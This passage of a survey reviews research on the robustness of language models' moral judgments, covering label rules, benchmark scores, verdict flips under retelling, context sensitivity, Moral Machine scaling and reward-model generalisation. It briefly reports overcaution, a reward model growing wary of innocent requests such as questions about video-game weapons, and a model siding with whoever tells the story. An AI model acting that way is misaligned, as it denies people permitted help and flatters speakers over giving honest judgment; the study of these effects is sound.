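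Part of the loss may come from the labels, because different teams annotated the two collections. The categories also differed, so Skórski and Landowska merged some of them. Following common practice in the field, they counted a concern as present if any annotator had marked it. Under this rule, a text is more likely to get a positive label when more people annotate it. If each annotator independently marks loyalty by mistake in 10% of texts without it, three annotators will give 27% of those texts a positive label, and five will give 41%.

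Skórski and Landowska also prompted large models with the same texts and concluded that fine-tuning remains superior. Their figures support this for models trained on the right platform. The table averages F1 over the five specific concerns. (F1 here combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.)

| Model | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same platform | 0.58 | 0.74 |
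| DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The second row is the fairer comparison for a prompted model, which has not learned from the test platform's labels either. There, the fine-tuned model's lead shrinks to 0.03 on Reddit and 0.07 on Twitter. Even this comparison may favor DeBERTa, because the researchers could choose the cut-off for its scores, whereas Claude answered only yes or no.

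### One model under two labelling rules

The prompted models mostly failed by missing moral concerns that an annotator had marked. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% of the comments labelled for loyalty and 70% of those labelled for sanctity, while GPT-4o-mini missed about 90% of each. A month later, the same two researchers reported in *Beyond Human Judgment* that large models miss far less than people do. The two papers differ mainly in how the researchers determined which labels were correct.

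Skorski and Landowska estimated how reliable each annotator was and combined their marks accordingly, rather than accepting a label whenever any annotator marked it. For each possible label, the method multiplies how common the label is by the probability that these annotators would have given these answers if it were correct. Suppose that 10% of texts express loyalty, and that each annotator notices it half the time and wrongly marks it in 5% of other texts. If one of three annotators marks a text, the probability that it expresses loyalty is only about 24%. If two do, it is about 85%. A single mark is therefore usually weak evidence under this method, although it would be enough if any annotator's mark were accepted.

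The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's errors on the Reddit comments under both rules.

| Moral concern | Missed, any annotator's mark | Missed, estimated label | False alarms, any annotator's mark | False alarms, estimated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% | 6% | 10% |

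The two papers may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. Changing the labelling rule affected this model more than changing the platform affected DeBERTa.

The second rule is also weak because Skorski and Landowska counted the language model as one more annotator when they estimated the correct labels, so its answers helped determine the labels it was scored against. The effect is probably modest for tweets and Reddit comments, which have between three and four human annotations each. The news texts have only about 1.3 each, so the model may have supplied close to half of the evidence. The models ranked highest against human annotators on these news texts, which makes that result the least trustworthy. The method also assumes that each text has one correct label and that all disagreement is error, which is doubtful when annotators hold different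 moral views.

Averaged across Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy was between 81.5% and 83.7% on each of the three collections. These results don't show whether prompted models avoid the losses that fine-tuned models suffer when the source changes, because none of the collections is known to be in-distribution for the prompted models. There is therefore no in-distribution score to compare against.

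### Current models on ETHICS and similar tests

ETHICS, a widely used moral benchmark from 2020, contains short scenarios in five categories. Models judge, for example, whether an act is wrong, whether an excuse is reasonable, or which of two outcomes is better. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 scenarios, avoiding those a model could solve from surface cues, and had three people relabel each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of them.

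The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, but a person might match the majority of three more often than that, because a majority is more stable than a single annotator. A fourth person would match the majority about 93% of the time if the disagreement came from random slips, and about 88% if it came from contested cases. The three models are therefore between zero and five points behind a typical annotator.

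Machidon and colleagues also tested two sizes each of the open model families Gemma and GaMS. GaMS is built on Gemma and centred on Slovene. The table shows how often each model matched the majority.

| Category | Gemma 12B → 27B | GaMS 12B → 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 91% → 92% | 80% → 88% |
| Duties and excuses | 82% → 89% | 81% → 74% |
| Justice | 81% → 73% | 76% → 73% |
| Which outcome is better | 51% → 88% | 78% → 79% |
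| Character traits | 88% → 88% | 85% → 87% |
| Overall | 79% → 86% | 80% → 80% |

Gemma's overall gain comes entirely from the category that asks for a choice between two outcomes, where the smaller model did no better than random guessing. On the other four categories, both sizes average about 85%. Each category has only 100 scenarios, so differences under about ten points could easily be due to chance. In these two families, roughly doubling the number of parameters did not reliably improve moral judgment.

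Scores on other moral tests vary much more. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested models on Moral Stories, in which a model picks the more moral of two actions. GPT-5 chose correctly 98.8% of the time, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters 74.8%, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion 49.9%. Parameter count can't explain the 25-point difference between the two open models, which are almost the same size. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks for a rating from "very bad" to "very good", all three scored between 50% and 57%. One plausible reason these scores are so close is that people seldom agree on the line between "bad" and "very bad".

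The form of the prompt also affects accuracy. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 60.8% when the models reasoned in set steps and could draw on any ethical theory, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one theory.

None of these models was fine-tuned on the tests, but ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101 had been public for years before the newest models appeared. The scores show how well current models match people on familiar kinds of moral question, not how much accuracy they would lose on unfamiliar ones.

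Machidon and colleagues argue that models may do worse on new cases because they reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. They asked people and models to choose the moral principles behind each judgment that an act was wrong. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 between frontier models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. People's choices therefore overlapped only slightly less with models' choices than with each other's. The reasons a model states also may not be what produced its verdict.

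Still, the argument leads to a testable prediction. If a person condemns broken promises as breaches of trust and a model condemns them as disrespectful, the two will agree on most cases but may disagree when someone breaks a promise politely.

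## Moral verdicts when the same case is told differently

To test whether a model judges the same case consistently, researchers ask it for a moral verdict, retell the case, and ask again. For example, the second version might describe the same promise being broken more politely. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, which helps when people disagree about them.

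Whether a flipped verdict is a mistake depends on what the retelling changed. A verdict on a quarrel between flatmates shouldn't change because of a typo or a different order of answer options, but it may rightly change if the new version reveals that one of them was ill. The ideal flip rate is therefore zero for changes of wording and unknown for changes of fact. Even for wording, a low flip rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a program that always blames the narrator never flips, just as a program that tosses a coin has no gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

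### Rewritten Reddit posts and the noise floor

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. For each post, a model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, rewrote every post in 11 ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, though one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

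The four judging models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Their developers have since replaced them, so the results do not cover current models.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may change its verdict on an unchanged post. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model every original post three times. The noise floor is the share of posts whose three verdicts were not all the same. They took the most common of the three as the model's normal verdict, and counted a flip when its verdict on a rewritten post differed from that.

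| Model | Noise floor | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant remark about the weather. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which the paper treats as largely noise because the models' own inconsistency ranges from 4 to 13%. But GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts at nearly twice its own inconsistency rate.

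The floor also overstates how many flips chance would produce, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from their majority. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 99% of the time. Three runs will disagree about 3% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority only about 1% of the time. If the model wavers evenly between two verdicts, the figures are 75% and 50%. So when a model wavers between two verdicts, chance alone should produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the floor. That would be 1.3 to 2.6% for GPT-4.1, well below its actual 7.3%, and 4.5 to 8.9% for DeepSeek, a range that includes its actual 8.2%. Surface edits therefore probably did change some verdicts, perhaps two to five in a hundred on average.

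Some verdicts flipped far more often than others. When a model had blamed the other party, as it did in 55.6% of cases, 8.9% of verdicts flipped, compared with 50.6% when it had blamed everyone. For verdicts that blamed no one, the paper gives a flip rate of 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. Rewriting also flipped verdicts most easily on posts where the model's answers already varied. A low average flip rate can therefore hide a high rate on hard cases, which are presumably the ones people most want advice about.

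### A change of narration

Changing the narration flipped 24.3% of verdicts, clearly more than noise can explain. Rewriting the post as a third-person account of "the main person" flipped 27.3%, while keeping the first person but removing all traces of Reddit flipped 21.3%.

The second of these figures complicates the result, because the narrator is the same in that version. In the paper's example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" But the instructions did change. For the original posts, the label "Not the Asshole" meant that the other party was to blame. One of the first-person prompts instead offered "not in the wrong", which leaves open whether anyone else is. A model could therefore reasonably pick a different label without judging the story differently.

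Moving from first to third person raised the flip rate by only another six points, so much of the 24.3% may come from the new labels and the lost Reddit context. Testing the new labels on the original posts would settle this. Some flips also matter more than others. Across all rewrites, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, but for GPT-4.1 only 28% did. Most of its flips were between verdicts such as "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault".

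### A change in the form of the answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts unchanged and varied how the model had to answer. In the standard format, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. In the second, it explained first, and in the third, the instructions were placed in the system message, a separate slot for standing instructions. In a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, any two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

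On the 100 unaltered posts in that sample, having the models explain before giving a verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions flipped 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude's.

The sample doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that format matters more than anything in the story, because it contained equal numbers of cases for each of the four main verdicts, as given by GPT-4.1. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which is by far the most stable answer. The sample therefore has too many cases whose verdicts flip easily, and its flip rates are not comparable with the 24.3% from the full set. They still show that a benchmark score from one format is a poor guide to how a model will judge in another.

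The most realistic test gave the models only the post, with no instruction to judge it, as a person asking a chatbot for advice might. Verdicts then differed from the standard format 55% of the time, and the share of posts on which the models blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this difference is measurement error. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and in a check it agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of them, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%. It also reported "no verdict" more than twice as often as the raters did. Still, sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold drop in blame.

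### Option labels, yes-or-no questions and translation

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive even to small changes of format, such as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models could not be upheld.

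The wording of the question has a more systematic effect. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. In a study with 490 participants, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If someone has seen a colleague steal, a model with this bias may answer "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?", and so recommend opposite actions. People showed no such bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' bias persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas.

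Cheung and colleagues also found that models endorsed inaction over action more strongly than people did. This is harder to call an error than a preference for the word "no", which no moral view supports. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction may express a moral view, even if an exaggerated one.

Translation is another way to tell the same case differently. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated 460 short dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models, with the options in both orders. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. How closely a model matched human choices varied significantly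 between languages, but the match was not noticeably worse in languages with little text online.

That second finding is surprising given the result of Held and colleagues, whose small models fell further behind on the English of countries with few English speakers online. But most of the models matched people poorly overall, so they had less room to do worse in minor languages. Variation between languages also doesn't necessarily mean a model is inconsistent. People's choices differ between countries, so a model that answered identically in every language would still match some speakers better than others. Whether it should answer identically is a moral question. Someone who thinks the right choice depends on local norms would want the verdict to change with the community, though perhaps not with the language alone.

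### Later models and training for consistency

Models from 2026 look steadier in at least one respect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares verdicts with and without extended reasoning, taking the majority of three answers each time. Switching reasoning on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The ethical framework that a model cited changed more often than its verdict. This test does not retell the story, however, and reasoning alone does not make verdicts stable across answer formats. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four earlier reasoning models with their answer formats, 19.4% of verdicts still flipped.

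Developers can train a model to be more consistent, but perhaps only in the way they target. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own scores for moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the share of posts in which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When the two sides of a dispute each told their story, the model sided with whoever was speaking about as often as before (45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after). A buyer who tested only the order of the options might have assumed that the model's moral judgment had improved.

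### Context that may rightly change the verdict

Some retellings add something a reasonable judge might take into account. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the narrator admit, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", 12.1% of verdicts flipped. A history of such behaviour is evidence about who is at fault. When the narrator instead insisted on having done nothing wrong, the models blamed the narrator slightly more often, by 1.9 points. The insistence adds no fact about the quarrel, though a human reader might well react the same way.

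Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied such changes systematically. Each of their 302 dilemmas offers one action that breaks a moral rule and one that keeps it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added up to three kinds of context:

- Consequences: killing the leader could also prevent further crimes by the gang.
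- Emotion: the hostages' terrified screams are audible on a recording.
- Relationship: the hostages are the reader's own family.

Moral theories differ on which of these should count. Preventing further crimes is a reason to act under almost any view that weighs outcomes. A reader could have guessed most of what the screams add. A strict utilitarian would give the family no special weight, while most people think they owe more to their relatives than to strangers.

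The researchers tested 22 models, from 4 billion to over 600 billion parameters. They asked about each version 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the options, and averaged the answers to largely cancel out the effects of wording and order. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Adding context made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequences had the largest effect on average, followed by emotion and relationship. Letting two models reason first changed the shifts by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's shift from added consequences fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

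Sauter and Schirmer adjusted this sensitivity by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activations of a small Llama model. They could strengthen the model's response to context or cancel it, though scores on other benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points. A developer can therefore control how much context affects a model's verdicts, but first has to decide how much it should.

### A line that is not an accuracy trend

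Sauter and Schirmer then plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule in the altered dilemmas against its average in the original ones. The points fell near a line for each kind of context. The last two columns of the table apply these lines to models that break the rule 30% and 50% of the time in the original dilemmas.

| Added context | Slope (95% interval) | Intercept | Shift from 30% | Shift from 50% |
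|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 1.07 (0.86 to 1.28) | 0.07 | +9.1 points | +10.5 points |
| Emotion | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) | 0.12 | +8.1 points | +5.5 points |
| Relationship | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.04) | 0.10 | +6.7 points | +4.5 points |

The three intervals are too wide to show that context shifts every model by about the same amount, however strictly it follows rules at the start. The paper draws that conclusion because all three intervals include a slope of 1. But with a slope of 0.72, a model that began 20 points more willing to break the rule would shift by 5.6 points less, a large difference when typical shifts are 5 to 15 points.

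The graph resembles the accuracy trend described earlier, but neither axis measures correctness. A model above the accuracy trend is right more often than expected, whereas a model above one of these lines only responds more strongly to context than others do, which is good if the context should matter and bad if it shouldn't. A model that ignored context completely would lie on the diagonal, where both probabilities are equal. On the accuracy graph, a model on the diagonal lost no accuracy in the shift, but here it could equally have followed a rule it should have broken to save someone's family.

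The slope is also less informative than it looks, because both axes use essentially the same dilemmas with a sentence or so changed. If the added context had no effect, the slope would be exactly 1. The finding comes from the intercepts, which show that the models' answers shifted in the same direction. Each point averages over many dilemmas, so two models at the same point may have changed their answers on different dilemmas.

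### Agreement on the case and agreement on the context

Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, mostly young Europeans, to test whether models respond to context as people do. People also became more willing to break the rule, but context about relationships had the largest effect on them (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to consequences. The researchers suggest that people answered by intuition, as the survey asked, while models respond to reasons stated explicitly in the text.

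The next table shows how often each model agreed with people on the original dilemmas (leaning towards breaking the rule, leaning against, or near even). It also shows whether context changed the model's judgments most in the same dilemmas where it changed people's judgments most.

| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Correlation, consequences | Correlation, emotion | Correlation, relationship |
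|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people on barely a third of the original dilemmas, yet when context was added, its verdicts shifted more like theirs than GPT-4.1's did. So a model that matches people's verdicts on familiar cases may still disagree with them when the circumstances change. In one kind of case, where a military order required the reader to stand down while civilians were in danger, every added context changed people's verdicts a lot but hardly affected the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat an order inside a story as binding.

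The individual correlations are less reliable than the general point. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only 6 of the study's 66 do. The human data are also noisy. If the 132 people were spread evenly, about 33 judged each version of a dilemma, so the human shift for any one dilemma has a standard error of roughly 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded to context exactly as people do would show only a moderate correlation with these measurements.

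### Larger models and context

An appendix to the same study groups the models by size and compares them on the 108 dilemmas that have all three kinds of context. Answers are "near-even" when a model chose to break the rule between 40% and 60% of the time.

| Parameters | Models | Near-even answers | Shift, consequences | Shift, emotion | Shift, relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 11 | 17.0% | 10.8 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 points |
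| 10 to 100 billion | 2 | 5.6% | 12.1 points | 9.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 6.5% | 11.7 points | 9.2 points | 10.7 points |

The larger models gave firmer answers to the original dilemmas, but their answers shifted more in response to emotion and relationship. They are less robust if robustness means never changing a verdict. They also look more like people, who shifted by 12.2 points for relationship on a smaller set of dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer call parameter count a primary determinant of sensitivity, but these averages don't support a claim that strong. The group of largest models consists of two versions of DeepSeek-V3, and seven of the 22 models are missing because their developers have not disclosed their size.

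### Size and the Moral Machine

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) provides a broader comparison of model sizes. It gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to 52 models and estimated nine preferences for each. A preference of 0.6 for people over pets means that being human raises the chance of being spared by 60 percentage points. The distance between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine preferences. A model is at a distance of 0.9 if it differs from people by 0.3 on every preference, or if it differs by 0.9 on one and matches them on the other eight.

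Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, and most with 8 billion or fewer had distances of 1.1 to 1.6, but there were many exceptions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was closer to people than the 3-billion one (1.2 against 1.5), and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was at 0.8, while its successor of the same size was at 1.6. Newer commercial models were not reliably closer either. GPT-4 was the closest of all the models, at 0.6, and the newer GPT-4o was at 0.9 to 1.0.

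A model that chose at random would have no preferences, so all nine of its preference values would be zero, and its distance from the human values in the paper would be at least 1.1. Many of the small models did no better than that. Part of the trend with size may therefore reflect small models failing to follow the task at all and larger ones starting to give meaningful answers. The study also labelled its options "Case 1" and "Case 2", the format that Oh and Demberg found to be unreliable.

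A larger comparison found a stronger trend. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and fits a power law:

distance from human preferences ∝ (number of parameters)^(−0.10)

Under the fitted law, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase. Larger models also varied less among themselves. Size explains half of the variation in distance (R² = 0.50), and a logarithmic curve fits almost as well (0.47), so the exact form of the law is uncertain. The comparison also spans different model families, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences between small and large models.

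Neither study compares a model's judgments on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so neither measures robustness to distribution shift. The Moral Machine's results were published in 2018, and the pretraining data of many of the models probably included descriptions of them. Agreement with people is also not always desirable. The human participants tended to spare the athletic over the overweight and executives over the homeless. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics, so a model that followed it would be further from the human average. Where models shared a human preference, theirs was often stronger. GPT-4's preferences for people over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones both exceeded 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for humans, so other considerations almost never outweighed them.

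### Exceptions to familiar and invented rules

Asking models when a rule may be broken is a better test of how they handle unfamiliar cases, because researchers can invent circumstances that no model has read about. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, assembled 148 cases under three rules. The first forbids jumping a queue, and the second forbids interfering with a neighbour's property. For the third, they invented a summer camp that bans cannonballing into the pool because the splashing would ruin the children's art or the noise would distract them.

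The models had to classify each action as allowed or not allowed, and the correct answer was whatever most of the people surveyed said. Of these people, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of the queue, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours do so. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for "allowed" and "not allowed", weighted by the number of cases in each class.

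| Method | All cases | Queue | Property | Invented pool rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always keep the rule | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT, step by step | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, applied the rule almost regardless of the circumstances. In over 98% of its mistakes, it rejected an exception that people would allow. When prompted for an explanation, it usually quoted the rule and ignored what was special about the case. For example, it would forbid cannonballs because of the art class even on a day with no art class.

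In the last row, the researchers asked the model what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it before asking for a verdict. This improved results a great deal for queues, hardly at all for property, and by only 3.5 points for the invented rule, which has just 28 cases. The method therefore helped most with a rule that must have appeared very often in the pretraining data, and helped little with the new one.

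These results are out of date. The models Sauter and Schirmer tested do respond to circumstances, but a general shift towards breaking rules doesn't show that they make the same exceptions as people. People also disagree about some exceptions, since only about 70% would let a child cannonball into the pool to escape a bee.

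## Models of human preference, and the shift that optimization creates

Developers who want a chatbot to respect people's judgments usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They rarely collect verdicts on moral cases. They then train a preference model (also called a reward model) to predict people's choices between responses. This model stands in for people while the chatbot trains, so its errors can become the chatbot's errors.

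### From choices to rewards

A preference model gives every response a number, its reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If r_A is 1.5 and r_B is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% probability that the person chooses A. If they choose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If they choose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

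The difference between the rewards is the logit of the predicted probability. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. Doubt and disagreement can also produce the same difference in reward. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the model learns a difference of about 0.4, just as it would if everyone leaned slightly towards A.

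### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested whether preference models improve with size and data as text predictors do. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, and the one with more net votes was treated as preferred. They then tested the models on comparisons from other sources, mostly between chatbot responses, which are out of distribution for a model trained on forum votes.

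| Kind of test | What makes a response worse or better | Test loss as training pairs increased |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | The worse response contains a factual error, or is off-topic or incomplete | Fell as a power law at every size |
| Right answers (six tests) | The better response solves the problem or follows the instruction | 1.5B: no improvement. 7B: slight improvement on two tests, higher loss on some harder ones. 72B: fell throughout |
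| Subjective preference | Users of Chatbot Arena, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred the better response | Soon levelled off or rose at every size |

Accuracy on held-out forum votes rose with both size and training. ID and OOD performance therefore improved together on planted flaws and, in the largest model, on right answers, but OOD performance on subjective preferences did not improve with ID performance. With only three model sizes and no baseline trend, the study can't show whether the larger models have any effective robustness.

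The 72B model's loss dropped suddenly late in training, at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model having learned a more general representation of preference, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

### Why subjective scores stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suspect noisy labels and conflicting tastes, especially in style. Random label noise would normally shrink a trend in accuracy rather than remove it. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy rose from 70% to 90% would still appear to rise from 60% to 70%.

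The trend could disappear if Chatbot Arena users and forum voters prefer different things. Early in training, the models picked the preferred forum reply 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Nearly all later improvement came from pairs where people preferred the shorter reply. If Arena users reward length more than forum voters do, a model that learns to rely less on length will start to disagree with Arena users.

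To test this, the researchers measured each response's length, lists, headings and bold text, and adjusted the comparison for them. This changed the results a lot for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the 72B model then mostly outperformed the 7B one. Extra training data still brought no improvement, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question. The adjustment hardly changed the flat results with trained annotators, so style can't explain those either.

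A better test would collect many judgments of each pair, including some from people who share StackExchange voters' tastes. If the problem is noise, a trend should appear once researchers average the judgments. If the problem is a difference in tastes, the trend should appear mainly among the people who share the voters' tastes.

In a related experiment, the best amount of training data depended on the grader. The preference models picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and AI graders scored those responses on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the grader is told to value concise answers, scores improved until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the grader is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, the 72B model scored highest after 0.6 million pairs.

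### Safety and harmlessness

On a test of harmlessness called RMB, loss fell with training for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues trace the rise to requests that only look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The models stayed good at recognising the right response to truly harmful requests but became more cautious about innocent ones. The researchers suggest that an answer about a game might also apply to real weapons, in which case some of the caution would be reasonable.

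They also fine-tuned the forum-trained models on three ordinary preference datasets. The table gives accuracy after the adjustment for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Helpfulness, 7B → 72B | Harmlessness, 7B → 72B | RewardBench safety, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 77.0% → 78.5% | 74.0% → 70.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 78.8% → 81.7% | 70.9% → 68.4% | 89.5% → 93.5% |
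| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 79.3% → 80.9% | 63.8% → 60.0% | 92.0% → 92.0% |

In all three cases, the larger model judged helpfulness better and harmlessness worse. Without the forum training, it was also worse at judging harmlessness, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. GPT-4 supplied most of the harmlessness labels, so a lower score means less agreement with GPT-4 about what is harmless. Size had no consistent effect on scores for RewardBench's safety questions.

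### What votes on mathematics teach

The topic of the training data mattered surprisingly little. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums. The table shows its accuracy on Chatbot Arena users' choices and on two broader benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Source of the votes | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
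|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all topics | 62.8% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

The model learned as much about general preferences from votes on mathematics answers as from votes on every topic. The researchers conclude that human preferences transfer across domains, at least within a community whose members vote in similar ways. Another possibility is that the pretrained model already represents what makes an answer clear, relevant and complete, and that training on almost any careful votes teaches it to use that knowledge. Either way, the result supports the idea that judgments learned on one subject apply to another.

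### Explicit and implicit rewards

Two preference models can learn from the same pairs and still generalise very differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs built on the same language models. An explicit reward model adds a layer that converts the internal representation of a whole response into a reward. An implicit one has no such layer, and its reward measures how much more probable the response has become since training began:

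implicit reward = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

β is a fixed constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on comparisons without a separate preference model, relies on this implicit reward.

The table averages accuracy over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
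| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better with new wording, while implicit models did as well or better in a new domain. The implicit models' accuracy was higher on mathematics and code (72.0%) than on familiar chat, so those test pairs may be easier for them. Razin and colleagues do not explain the implicit models' advantage in the new domain.

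They do explain why implicit models handle new wording poorly. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of others that could replace it, including phrases with the same meaning. In a small experiment, they trained both designs to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the replies. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Their proof covers only one-token responses and frozen internal representations, but the experiments had neither restriction.

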